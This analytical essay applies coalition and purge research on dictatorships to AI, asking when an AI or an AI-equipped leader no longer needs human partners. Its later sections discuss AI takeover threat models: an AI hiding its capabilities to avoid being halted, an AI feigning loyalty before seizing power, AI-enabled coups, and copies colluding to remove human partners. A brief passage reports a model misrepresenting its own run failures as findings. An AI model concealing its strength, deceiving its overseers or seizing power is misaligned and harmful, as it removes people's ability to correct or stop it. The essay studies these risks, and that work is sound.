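Goldring and Matthews followed 289 individual members of 32 ruling bodies, such as juntas and party politburos, that took power between 1948 and 2000 in coups that replaced a whole regime. They counted a purge only if the leader expelled someone from the ruling body and took away every other post that carried political power. By this standard, the leaders purged 31 people, or 11 per cent.

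| Member of the ruling body | Number | Number the leader purged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military or security, leading part in the coup | 82 | 14 | 17% |
| Military or security, minor part or none | 114 | 4 | 4% |
| Civilian, leading part in the coup | 9 | 1 | 11% |
| Civilian, minor part or none | 84 | 12 | 14% |

Among the military and security members, those who had led the coup were about five times as likely to be purged as the others. The gap was wider when Goldring and Matthews controlled for differences between rulers and years, and for factors such as each member's length of service. With these controls, they estimated that a leading plotter had a 6.4 per cent chance of being purged in any one year, compared with less than 0.5 per cent for another officer.

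Only four officers in the second row lost their places, so two or three more would have changed the ratio a good deal. In the regression, the term that separates leading military plotters from everyone else is significant only at the 10 per cent level, although the difference between the two estimated chances is significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The sample is also not random, because Goldring and Matthews chose ruling bodies for their variety and the quality of their records.

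The overall rate of 11 per cent probably understates the danger to a ruler's partners when the ruler lasts, because some of the 32 bodies hardly had time to purge anyone. Guatemala's military council of 1954, for example, was in power only from 27 to 29 June.

Goldring and Matthews expected civilians who led a coup to face the greatest danger, because a dictator has reason to fear them and does not need them to command troops. The data do not support this, but they include only nine such people, and five of the eight who survived came from one case, the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in 1948. The strict definition of a purge also leaves out some removals. In Afghanistan, President Taraki sent his deputy, Babrak Karmal, to Prague as ambassador in 1978, while keeping Hafizullah Amin, who later had Taraki killed. Karmal kept a seat on the party's central committee, so he does not count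 as purged.

In Iraq, the new ruler removed the allies he should have removed by this logic, but still lost power to one he had kept. General Hardan al-Tikriti led the capture of the prime minister in the 1968 coup and became defence minister under the new president, Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr. By 1970 Saddam Hussein, who had played only a small part in the coup, had persuaded al-Bakr that al-Tikriti was plotting against him. Al-Bakr dismissed and exiled al-Tikriti and sent another leading coup plotter abroad as an ambassador. An assassin later killed al-Tikriti in Kuwait. In 1979 Saddam forced al-Bakr to resign.

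In *To Purge or Not to Purge*, Goldring and Matthews (2021) studied 16 regimes between 1922 and 2020 and found that dictators were more likely to purge people who had entered the ruling group with them than people who joined later. Later arrivals owe their places to the leader, whereas founding members can bargain for powerful posts while the new ruler still needs help. Founding members also fill their departments with followers and know one another well enough to plot together.

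In the earlier study, Goldring and Matthews also expected dictators to prefer imprisoning purged founding members, because an exiled founder can go on plotting and an execution may provoke his followers. They found moderate evidence for this preference, especially over execution.

### Why do the others not stop it?

Partners who expect to be purged next should protect one another, as the three officers with powers of 3, 4 and 5 did. But those officers could stop a purge without risking anything, by refusing to take part. A dictator who already commands the forces he needs can purge a partner without the others' help, so they have to oppose him to stop it, at some risk to themselves.

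*Strong elites, weak resistance* (2026) argues that members of a ruling coalition who are strong enough to resist a dictator often fail to do so because each leaves the burden of resisting to the others. This collective action problem means that having several strong partners can make resistance less likely.

The volunteer's dilemma, a standard game, shows how. Suppose that each officer would lose 10 if a dictator took more power, and that any officer could stop him alone by giving up 6. A lone officer would act, because he gives up 6 to save 10. If there are several officers, each would rather someone else acted.

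When the officers decide separately and all follow the same strategy, each must expect to do equally well whether or not he acts. That happens when he sees a 60 per cent chance that nobody else will act. Acting then saves him 6 on average (60 per cent of 10), which equals the amount he loses by acting.

| Officers who could stop the dictator | Chance that each one acts | Chance that nobody acts |
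|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 36% |
| 5 | 12% | 53% |
| 10 | 6% | 57% |

With ten officers, each of them strong enough to stop the dictator alone, he succeeds more often than not.

The officers could avoid this by agreeing in advance to share the risk, but they would have to reveal what they think of the dictator. Sudduth observes that people in a dictatorship have good reason to hide their opinions, because the ruler can punish them for opposition. Few officers are strong enough to act alone. Kaire (2024) argues in *Can't Coalesce, Can't Constrain* that regime members' influence depends on whether they can combine their strength. The number of powerful people around a dictator is therefore a poor guide to how safe those people are.

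### Unneeded or dangerous?

A leader may remove a partner because the partner's share is worth more than his help, or because the leader fears him. Only the first reason is Riker's. Writers on purges often conflate the two, since both end in the partner's removal, but they should leave different evidence.

| | If the partner is unneeded | If the partner is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Who goes first | Whoever adds least for what he receives | Whoever is best able to overthrow the leader |
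| What happens to his post | The others divide its benefits | The leader gives it to someone more loyal, or keeps it |
| When the leader acts | Once victory is secure | While the partner is too weak to hit back |
| When it stops | At the smallest coalition that can still win | When nobody left is a threat |

Most of the evidence from dictatorships fits the right-hand column, but Sudduth's evidence fits because of how Sudduth defined a purge. Sudduth counted an officer's removal only if he was popular enough to be a potential threat, had criticised the leader's policy, or was suspected of plotting. An officer dropped as a needless expense would not appear in the data. The study is therefore good evidence about when leaders remove dangerous partners, but it can't show whether they also remove harmless ones.

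Sudduth also notes that a leader who removes strong officers usually takes over their positions himself or gives them to loyalists. If he appoints someone new, the coalition changes members without shrinking. Leaders who had already carried out more purges were more likely to carry out another, so there is no sign in these data that they stopped purging once their coalitions reached a minimum size.

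The figures from Goldring and Matthews are more informative because they include people who had not shown that they could overthrow a ruler. The high purge rate among military plotters suggests that dictators acted out of fear. But they also purged 14 per cent of the civilians who had no leading part in the coup, compared with 4 per cent of the officers in the same position. Goldring and Matthews explain the difference by usefulness, since a regime that took power in a coup relies on officers to deal with protests and foreign enemies. Of the results in the purge studies, this is the closest to Riker's mechanism, because the less necessary partners were more likely to be purged.

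This is still not a clean test of whether dictators remove allies because they no longer need them. Civilians are easier to dismiss because they have no soldiers, as Goldring and Matthews acknowledge, so a dictator with some other complaint against a civilian could act on it more safely. Showing that lack of need was the reason would require knowing what each member contributed, what he received, and whether anyone replaced him.

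The two reasons can also be hard to separate in principle. In Sudduth's model, a leader pays officers according to their ability to rebel, so the most dangerous officer is also the most expensive. If someone else could do his job, removing him both saves money and reduces the danger.

Sometimes a leader first makes a partner unnecessary and then removes him for being dangerous. After Chile's 1973 coup, the heads of the army, navy, air force and police formed a junta that could decide only by unanimous vote. None was surplus, because any one of them could block a decision. According to Goldring and Matthews, the army chief, Augusto Pinochet, forced the others to accept majority rule and give up the plan to rotate the chair. Three votes out of four were then enough, so each member had become surplus in Riker's sense. The air force chief, Gustavo Leigh, began working against Pinochet, and there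 were rumours of a coup to make Leigh president. Pinochet expelled him from both the junta and the air force. The immediate reason was fear, but under the old rule Leigh could have blocked the junta's decisions.

### Leaders who keep their partners

African cabinets have included more groups than they would if winners regularly shared power with as few people as possible. Patrick Francois, Ilia Rainer and Francesco Trebbi (2015), in *How Is Power Shared in Africa?*, compared the ethnic background of ministers with that of the population in 15 countries, most of them autocracies. They found large ruling coalitions in which ethnic groups held posts roughly in proportion to their numbers, even in the most powerful ministries. A leader whose own group and its closest allies made up 55 per cent of the population could have kept every post for them, but leaders usually gave the other groups a share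 too.

Francois, Rainer and Trebbi explain this by the danger of a revolution from outside the government and a coup from inside it. The leader therefore includes groups that he may not need in order to govern but would not want as enemies. Danger leads him to keep partners here, whereas in the military purges it led leaders to remove them. An officer who loses his command also loses much of his power to retaliate, while an ethnic group that loses its ministers still has its people and territory, and may have a new grievance. This resembles Butterworth's objection to Riker, in which a partner could keep his place because the losers could do better by acting together.

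Individual ministers can lose their posts even when their groups keep proportional shares, because a leader can replace a minister with someone from the same group. The African figures are strong evidence that leaders do not shed whole groups, but much weaker evidence about what happens to the particular people who helped a leader to power.

Revolutionary governments are another apparent exception. In *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022), Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way argue that regimes born in violent social revolutions last unusually long, partly because war against the revolution's enemies binds the leaders together. The survival of an outside enemy has a similar role in Wolford's article on victorious alliances. Cohesion may protect partners while the common danger lasts, but a regime can hold together even when some of its leaders are killed. Stalin had Zinoviev, Kamenev and Bukharin,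 three of the best-known Bolsheviks of 1917, executed between 1936 and 1938, yet the Soviet regime lasted until 1991.

Many dictators use milder measures than a purge. *Reshuffles or Dismissals* (Baturo and Olar, 2026) compares leaders who dismiss their ministers with leaders who move them to other posts, using data on authoritarian cabinets from 1967 to 2020 and on communist politburos. In a typical year, a dictator dismissed about one in seven of his top officials and moved another one in seven. If every official faced that risk of dismissal each year, fewer than half of the original group would remain after five years.

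Many of those dismissals were for old age, poor performance or no clear reason, so they do not measure the removal of surplus partners. Dictators who relied on moving officials between posts lasted longer in office, while those who relied on dismissals were more likely to lose power. Baturo and Olar argue that an official who expects another good post has a stake in the regime, and that moving him from office to office keeps him from building a following. They allowed for failed coups and signs of the leader's strength, but accept that the data cannot prove cause and effect. A dictator who is already secure may have less need to dismiss anyone.

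Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus is their main example. Eight men headed his security police, the KGB, between 1994 and 2020. Two went on to run the Security Council, one became defence minister, two became ambassadors, two took over important state companies and one retired. When mass protests followed the rigged election of 2020, hardly any senior officials deserted him.

Lukashenko moved these men out of a job in which they might have become dangerous, but he kept paying them in their next posts. If he had considered them too expensive to keep, he could have dismissed them instead.

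## When does one strong member make all the others unnecessary?

Lukashenko could not have ruled Belarus without a security service, though he could do without any one of its chiefs. An AI might not need a security service, because its strength could come from machines. A simple way to study the difference is to add one very strong member to a group of equals and count how many of the others it needs.

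Suppose 100 people have a strength of 1 each, an AI has a strength of *w*, and any group with more than half of the total strength wins. The total is 100 + *w*, so the AI needs more than (100 − *w*)/2 people on its side to win, and a group without the AI needs more than (100 + *w*)/2 people.

| Strength of the AI | Its share of total strength | People it needs | People needed to win without it | Its power index |
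|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33% | 26 | 76 | 50% |
| 80 | 44% | 11 | 91 | 79% |
| 99 | 49.7% | 1 | 100 | 98% |
| 101 | 50.2% | 0 | Impossible | 100% |

The last column uses a measure from Shapley and Shubik (1954), *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*. Members join a coalition one at a time in random order, and a member's power is the chance that their arrival turns it from a losing coalition into a winning one. An AI of strength 50 does this if between 26 and 75 people have joined before it, which covers 50 of its 101 possible places in the order. So it has about half of the power with a third of the strength. It already has almost all of the power by the time it becomes a dominant member.

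If the AI serves one of the 100 people, that leader and the AI count as a single member. With an AI of strength 99, they have a combined strength of 100 against 99 for everyone else, so the leader needs no human allies. If an AI of that strength has its own aims, it still needs one person, who need not be the leader, but at strength 101 it needs nobody.

### The price of a partner

People can lose most of their bargaining power while the AI still needs some of them. Suppose the winners divide 100 points, and all 100 people have agreed to leave the AI out and take 1 point each. An AI of strength 50 can break the agreement by offering 26 of them slightly more than 1 point each. It gives up about 26 points and keeps about 74. An AI of strength 80 needs only 11 people, and an AI of strength 99 needs only one.

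The price may then fall further. Once 26 people have accepted, the other 74 expect nothing, so any of them would gain by offering to replace one of the 26 for half a point, and someone else would gain by offering to do it for less. If people bargain one by one, their price falls towards zero, even though the AI can't win without 26 of them. In selectorate theory, a large pool of replacements saves leaders money in the same way.

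People can resist this by acting together. The 74 left out need only two of the AI's 26 partners to win without it, and they could offer those two a large share of the winnings. If people only want to stop the AI from winning, 75 of them can refuse its offers, since an AI of strength 50 can only tie with the remaining 25. Against an AI of strength 80, 90 people must refuse. Against one of strength 99, all 100 must refuse, because the AI needs only one partner to win.

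Game theorists call this last situation an *apex game*. The major player needs only one minor player to win, while the minor players can win without it only if they all combine. *Coalition Formation in General Apex Games Under Monotonic Power Indices* (Karos, 2013) defines a more general version in which the strong side needs a fixed quota of minor players, much as the weaker AIs do here.

### Strong enough to be feared

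An AI just short of dominance is in an excellent position if the losers only go without a share, but it may be in danger if the winners can eliminate people for good. The officers with powers of 3, 4 and 5 kept one another safe because the weaker of any two survivors would have been the next victim. In *Do Juntas Lead to Personal Rule?*, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2008) add a fourth officer with a power of 7.5, and the other three remove him even though he is the strongest.

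Officers 3, 4 and 5 together have 12 against the strongest officer's 7.5, and once he is gone, none of them has to fear another purge. If one of them joined him alone, he would later eliminate that partner. Acemoglu and colleagues mistakenly state that no winning coalition that includes him is stable. Officers 3 and 5 together outweigh him, as do 4 and 5, so either pair could share power with him safely. But they would get smaller shares than they would without him. Officer 3, for example, gets 25 per cent alongside 4 and 5 but only 19 per cent alongside 5 and the strongest officer. The three weaker officers therefore prefer to remove him.

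| Power of the fourth officer | Who remains | His share |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 3, 4 and 4.5 | 39% |
| 7.5 | 3, 4 and 5 | 0% |
| 11.5 | 3, 4 and 5 | 0% |
| 12.5 | He alone | 100% |

At 4.5 he is no longer the strongest, and officer 5 is removed instead. Between 5 and 12, extra power does not help him. Above 12 he outweighs the other three together and can remove them all. So a member who is growing stronger may be in the most danger shortly before he becomes safe from everyone.

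The strongest member sometimes keeps his place. *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) gives an example of four members with powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10. The three weaker members could remove 10, but 7 would then outweigh 2 and 4 combined and could eliminate both. Member 4 is safer with 7 and 10, who keep each other in check, so these three remove 2. So whether the others turn on a strong member depends on whether they would be safe from one another without him.

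Under the same rules, an AI of strength 80 needs only 11 of the 100 people to win, but it could then eliminate all 11. People who look ahead would so join it only in a group of about 80, which it could not overpower. They could not safely remove the AI either. That would take at least 91 people, and Acemoglu and colleagues show that a group of near-equals is stable only if its size is one less than a power of two, such as 31, 63 or 127. If 91 people removed the AI, 63 of them could then remove the other 28. The AI would therefore stay, with about 80 partners instead of the 11 it needed to win.

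This prediction is fragile because 127 people could remove the AI and stop there, but 126 could not. Real coalitions are unlikely to depend on a difference of one person. Still, the calculation shows that an AI may need far fewer partners to win than must join before any of them feels safe.

Winning coalitions in parliaments usually include the strongest party. In *Coalition Formation in Simple Games with Dominant Players*, Peleg looked for parties that outweigh all their partners within some winning coalition, as an AI of strength 50 outweighs the 26 people it needs. Peleg calls such a party dominant, although it may be far too weak to win alone. In data on nine democracies, 81 of the 105 parliaments without a majority party had a dominant party. Of the 102 winning coalitions that formed in those 81 parliaments, 83 included the dominant party. The exceptions almost all involved dominant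 parties at one end of the political spectrum, such as the French Communists between 1947 and 1951.

Parties have less reason than junta members to fear a strong partner, because they keep their seats when they lose their place in government. People might likewise accept a strong AI as a partner where rules protect the losers, and try to remove it where losers have no protection.

The officer with a power of 7.5 could also save himself by giving up weapons until his power fell between 4 and 5, though Acemoglu and colleagues caution that weakness is not generally an advantage. An AI might find it easier to hide its strength than to give it up. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, considers people who would halt a highly capable AI if they recognised it as one. If such AIs are fairly rare and expect to gain more than they lose by hiding their abilities,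 all of them do so, including any that mean people well but want to keep operating. The other members of a coalition might then learn how strong the AI is only after they have lost the ability to remove it.

### When the winner still needs something

A surplus partner, one who isn't needed to win, may still be needed for other things. An AI of strength 101 could defeat all 100 people and still rely on them for electricity, repairs and new chips, so it would harm itself by eliminating them. Conversely, an AI that needs nothing from people for its work may be too weak to defeat them.

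Mohseni uses the main model, which concerns humanity and AI in general, to ask when an AI that cares nothing for people would still leave them at least as well off as they were before AI. The two sides divide a fixed stock of resources, and the AI produces more if it keeps more. If people receive too little to keep working, the AI loses their cooperation and can produce only a fraction of its full output. That fraction, the *independence of the AI*, is 0 if the AI can do nothing without people and 1 if it needs nothing from them.

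In Mohseni's example, AI makes resources three times as productive in human hands, so people can live as well as before on a third of the resources. Suppose the AI would produce 100 if it had all the resources and full human cooperation.

| Independence of the AI | Output without human cooperation | Output if people get a third | Largest share the AI would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 67 | 80% |
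| 0.5 | 50 | 67 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 80 | 67 | 20% |
| 1 | 100 | 67 | 0% |

At an independence of 0.5, the AI produces 50 alone and 67 if it gives people a third of the resources, so it gains from the deal. At 0.8, it produces 80 alone and would refuse the same deal. It would offer people at most a fifth of the resources, which leaves them with 71 per cent of their former welfare on Mohseni's measure.

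Exchange can therefore keep people at their old level only if the AI's independence is below 1 minus the share they need. That share is the one that restores their old level or the one that keeps them able to work, whichever is larger. In this example, people need only 5 per cent to keep working but one-third to restore their old level, so the limit is two-thirds. The AI's capability does not affect the limit. An AI ten times as productive would make 500 alone and 667 with a deal, so it would accept or refuse the same terms.

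People may do worse than the table suggests, because the last column shows only what the AI would be willing to give. Bargaining guarantees each side no more than its disagreement payoff, which for people could be lower than what they had before AI, since an AI might outbid them for land and energy. If people would lose half of their former welfare when bargaining failed, an AI with enough bargaining power could leave them with only the other half, even if it could produce nothing without them. Mohseni also traces a path along which the AI's independence and bargaining power rise together. People fall below their old level on this path when the AI's independence reaches about 0.34, roughly half the theoretical limit.

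People have more leverage if they can damage the AI. Suppose the AI's full output is 100 and a breakdown would destroy 20 of it. At an independence of 0.8, the AI would be left with 60 instead of 80, so it would rather give people a third and produce 67. In the formula, this raises the limit on independence by 0.2. But if the AI's full output grows to 1,000 and people can still destroy only 20, the limit rises by just 0.02, and the AI again refuses to share.

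An AI that pays people only because they threaten it would be better off if they were gone. A dictator who pays a dangerous officer is in a similar position, and evidence from purges suggests that the dictator may remove the officer once the officer becomes weaker.

### Who has the leverage?

These results treat people as a single party. Mohseni also considers an AI that can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups. Each group names a price, and the AI chooses the cheapest. If the chosen group asks for more than its disagreement payoff (what it would get without a deal), another group gains by asking for slightly less, so the price falls to that payoff. This happens however much the AI depends on what the groups supply.

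The 26 partners of an AI of strength 50 are in the same position if they bargain one by one, because the AI needs 26 people but no particular person. Only a person or group the AI cannot replace has leverage over it, such as a group that jointly controls the whole supply of something the AI needs. In the example, the 75 people who could block an AI of strength 50 would be such a group. As the AI grows stronger, the group has to include nearly everyone, which makes it harder to hold together.

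A small group can have leverage if it controls something others depend on. In one of Mohseni's calculations, 5 per cent of the population controls the computing that the AI needs. Until the AI's independence passes 0.92, this elite stays better off than before AI, even if the AI does not care about people at all. At an independence of 0.5, everyone else already needs the AI to give their welfare a weight of at least 0.81 in its aims, on a scale from 0 to 1, to keep their old standard of living.

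The calculation also assumes that everyone else has less bargaining power than the elite and more to lose from a breakdown. If they matched the elite in both respects, they would keep their old standard of living at an independence of 0.5 even if the AI did not care about them. The size of the gap therefore depends on these two assumptions. But being replaceable is one reason to expect most people to have less bargaining power.

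### From humanity to a ruling coalition

Applying Mohseni's results to a ruling coalition is an inference, because the model has no leader, rival or purge. Its baseline for people's welfare is also life before AI, whereas a coalition member would compare his share with what he received before the coalition had an AI.

If the AI serves one leader, the two bargain together against the leader's allies. Mohseni allows for this by treating whoever controls an AI without aims of its own as the other party to the bargain. Independence then means the share of full output that the leader and the AI could produce without the allies. An AI that still needed some human work could make particular allies unnecessary if the leader could hire other people to do that work.

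If the AI has its own aims, the leader is one of the people it bargains with. He may have formal authority over everyone else, but he has leverage over the AI only if he controls something it needs and cannot get from another person. A leader who mainly gives orders might therefore become surplus sooner than a technician who keeps the AI running.

In *Collaborating with GenAI*, Taitler and Ben-Porat (2025) study a situation much closer to that of a leader with an AI. A manager chooses which workers to keep on a project and lets AI do the work of the rest. In their example, two workers are each entitled to 30 per cent of what the project earns. AI can do part of the second worker's job but none of the first's.

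Without AI, the project earns 4 and the manager keeps 1.6. When AI becomes available, the second worker does best by making no effort and letting AI do his part. If the manager replaces him with AI, the project earns only about 3.6, but the manager keeps 70 per cent of it, or 2.5. Riker's winners may likewise gain by dropping a partner even though the total shrinks. The first worker stays because the project would earn nothing without him.

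Taitler and Ben-Porat also found that the manager's best team can include someone who adds almost nothing directly. In their model, people work harder when others contribute more, so removing that person can lead another member to do less, and then another. The 100-person example can't capture this because it only adds up everyone's strength. A leader who judged allies one at a time might remove someone on whom the others' efforts depended. In Taitler and Ben-Porat's simulations, the best teams were usually large or small and rarely in between. If ruling coalitions behave similarly, one might keep nearly all its members for a long time and then drop many at once.

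### Do many copies count as one member?

An AI strong enough to dominate a coalition would probably run as many copies, and whether it needs partners depends on whether those copies act as one member. Suppose an AI of strength 101 consists of 101 copies with a strength of 1 each, and the other members are 100 people of the same strength. If the copies all act together, they need nobody else. If each copy pursues its own aims, there are 201 equal members, and the 100 people need only one copy to join them to win.

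Splitting an AI into even two rival blocs helps people considerably. An AI of strength 150 can defeat all 100 people alone. If it splits into two blocs of 75, each needs either the other bloc or 51 people to win. The people then have about half of the power on Shapley and Shubik's index, with only 40 per cent of the strength. Shapley and Shubik noticed that small holders can do better for their size than two equally large interests, and thought this made such a situation highly unstable. The two blocs have an obvious reason to merge, since together they could again defeat all the people.

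Damgaard faced a similar question when he chose to count Danish parties instead of legislators. Acemoglu and colleagues treat a group as an individual if it has clear preferences and its members can act together even when each might do better alone. Members that run the same software may not meet these conditions. The three representatives in Ali's bargaining games were all the same model but did not act as one, because each served a different group.

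Copies of a model that all obey one leader can therefore count as one member with him. If the copies serve three rival ministers, they should count as parts of three members, and the ministers may depend on one another no less than before. If the copies have aims of their own, their unity depends on those aims. They could cooperate easily if they all wanted the same change in the world, but they might fight over limited hardware if each wanted to keep itself running.

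Trust between copies would most endanger human partners whose safety depends on the others' suspicion of each other. If officers 3 and 4 in the original junta were copies that trusted each other completely, their combined power of 7 would let them remove officer 5, and neither would have to fear the other afterwards. Acemoglu and colleagues show that when members can merge permanently before the struggle begins, the smallest group strong enough to win merges and takes everything. The size principle then holds even where distrust would otherwise have kept extra members alive.

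If the AIs are rivals instead, Mohseni calculates that competition for people's help would raise people's share until it equals the full value of their cooperation. AIs that are copies of one model or have the same developer may bargain as one, though. The full value of people's cooperation is half of the resources at an independence of 0.5 but a fifth at 0.8, which is less than the third they need, however many AIs compete.

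## How much of what human partners provide can AI replace?

In the 100-person example, an AI of strength 101 needs no partners because only strength counts. Real allies do different things for a ruler. One commands troops, another collects taxes and a third keeps the power stations running. An AI might make one of them unnecessary years before the others. Mohseni's measure of independence combines all these contributions in one number, so a particular ally can't use it to judge whether he is safe.

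*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues in detail that AI could eventually replace all of a leader's human partners. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote it for Forethought, a research institute that studies the effects of advanced AI. Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse an order, and this dependence spreads power through society. AI that outperformed the best human experts and could also control robots could do these people's work. If it were also loyal to one person, that person would no longer have to win anyone over, and after a coup he could replace even his closest allies.

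The argument requires AI that can do a partner's work and is loyal to the leader. If an AI can do an officer's work but refuses illegal orders, a leader who replaces the officer with it is no freer to break the law than before. Davidson and his co-authors expect strong pressure to make AI obey the law, especially in armies and governments. They fear that a determined leader could overcome this pressure, most easily in a crisis.

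They also consider an AI that only pretends to serve the leader. They think the coup might then succeed for a while, until the AI seized power for itself. By then the leader might already have dismissed the people who could have helped him resist.

Davidson and his co-authors accept that all this would require AI far more capable than any that existed in April 2025. Since then, AI has progressed further in some kinds of work than in others.

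| What partners provide | Who provides it now | What AI would have to do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Armed force | Soldiers, police, commanders | Fight and keep order with machines that need no crew |
| Administration | Civil servants, tax collectors, judges | Carry out decisions across a country, including in unusual cases |
| Expert work | Engineers, scientists, analysts | Complete long projects and notice when a result is wrong |
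| Production | Farm, factory and transport workers | Run robots that can do the same jobs at a lower cost |
| Legitimacy | Voters, courts, religious leaders, journalists | Persuade people to accept the ruler, or make their acceptance unnecessary |
| Upkeep of the AI | Chip makers, power-station staff, technicians | Make its own chips, generate its own power and repair its own machines |

The last row describes a drawback of the other replacements. A leader who replaces soldiers with machines needs more people to maintain the machines.

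### Expert work

Replacement has probably gone furthest in expert work, where the measurements are also best. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

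The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. This changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but a consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error of that size, a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be as short as 12 hours or as long as 62.

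Even an AI with a 62-hour time horizon would not fully replace an expert. If a leader gives it a week's work and the result is sound half the time, the leader still needs someone who can tell good results from bad ones.

The research group Epoch AI tested models on work that its own staff do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded them as it would grade an employee. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Epoch still counted every task as a failure, because a person would have to find and fix the mistakes. In one pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying so little room to respond that 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then treated these failures as a key finding about the models, which a leader without an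 expert of his own might have believed.

Scores are rising quickly. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored about 82 per cent. But none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. They also tended to prefer their own output to better human work, so a leader could not safely replace the person who checks the results with them.

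AI models also showed weak judgement in METR's tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

AI companies have the skills and the motive to replace their own experts, so their experience is a good guide to what is possible. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that OpenAI built an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the priorities, judged the results and decided whether to release a system. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, summarised OpenAI's figures from November. OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of research tasks that take two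 to four hours, and failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models.

On OpenAI's own research, agents succeed about half the time on tasks of roughly three hours, not 27. The tasks differ, since METR's longest ones have checkable answers and real research often does not. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found a larger gap at a success rate of 80 per cent, where task lengths extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times those in Google's. Critics have replied that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, and that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies.

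Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and Newsroom America reports that it may have doubled the pace. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up of its own progress in October. The difference matters because AI that speeds up AI research would also replace human partners sooner in other ways.

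### Fewer experts for the same work

According to *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model of that name, AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, which seems reassuring for human partners.

That figure doesn't measure how many humans the company needs, which can fall a lot even if most changes still involve a person. Suppose 100 engineers each make one change a week without AI. With AI, 88 of those 100 changes still need a person, but each engineer can steer ten a week. Nine engineers are enough, and the other 91 are surplus unless the company wants more changes than before.

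The remaining engineers still have the important job of judging which of the AI's changes to keep. *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes a run in which the model worked unattended for 11 hours to speed up a large program. The model found six optimisations, which might have taken people far longer, and the engineers adopted two and rejected four.

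A ruler can pay and watch nine experts much more easily than 100. But the nine may be more dangerous, because each is harder to replace and they can more easily agree to strike.

### Administration, production and upkeep

All these tests concern work at a computer. Much of administration is also done at a computer, so the results suggest how it might be automated. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks and worse on tasks that require judgement. An AI that processes tax returns well may therefore still handle a dispute between two provinces badly. A ruler could then manage with fewer officials, but he would still want experienced people for the cases that matter most to him.

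Officials can also refuse orders, which no score measures. Davidson and his co-authors regard people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders as a crucial check on power throughout history. A leader might therefore prefer an AI that never refuses, even if it does an official's job somewhat worse, so replacement could begin before AI is as good as the people it replaces.

Production depends on robots. Forethought cites Benjamin Todd's rough 2025 estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to own and operate, and that mass production could bring this below $1. At that price, robots would be cheaper than almost any worker, but only for jobs they can do. Davidson and his co-authors acknowledge that robots would need significant technical progress to match people at every task. Rapid gains in software are weak evidence that robots will soon repair water mains or harvest vegetables.

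Maintaining the AI itself may be the hardest human contribution to replace, because a few suppliers control parts of what it requires. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. It uses lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, which depends on many specialised suppliers. A ruler elsewhere who relied on AI would have to buy from such companies, capture them or rebuild what they do, and all three would require skilled people.

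A supplier's leverage also depends on how soon a refusal would do harm. If a ruler could buy no more chips and a tenth of his remaining chips failed each year, he would still have 59 per cent of them after five years. By contrast, the staff of his power stations could shut down all his chips in an afternoon. Chip makers can therefore do little to stop a sudden seizure of power by someone who already has enough chips, though they could weaken his rule over many years, especially if his rivals could still buy better chips.

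### Winning with a small part of the army

Someone who wants to seize power doesn't need to replace a whole army with machines, which could mean replacing hundreds of thousands of people. Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions, when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening.

In episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Davidson explained this with an argument from *Seizing Power*, a book by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Soldiers do not want to fight their own side and want to be with whoever wins, so each supports the leader he expects the others to support. If plotters convince the army that they have already won, soldiers who dislike them will stay quiet, because each believes the rest have accepted the new ruler.

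A winning coalition can be smaller when some units don't take sides. If an army has 100 equally strong units and all of them take sides, a plotter needs 51. If 80 stay in their barracks, 11 of the remaining 20 are enough. Davidson suggested that a leader could succeed if 10 per cent of a military's AI systems were loyal to him and the other 90 per cent did nothing during the crisis.

So AI might supply enough force to win long before it could replace an army. But the 80 units that stayed in their barracks would still exist the next day. If their officers learned that most of them opposed the new ruler, they could remove him. His 11 units would have won without being a dominant member, and he would still depend on the other units not to act against him.

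Machines had not replaced soldiers even to this extent when Davidson and his co-authors wrote. They described the military AI of early 2025 as designed to follow instructions, with human operators responsible for using it legally. Drones did much of the killing in Ukraine by then, but people launched them, repaired them and steered most of them.

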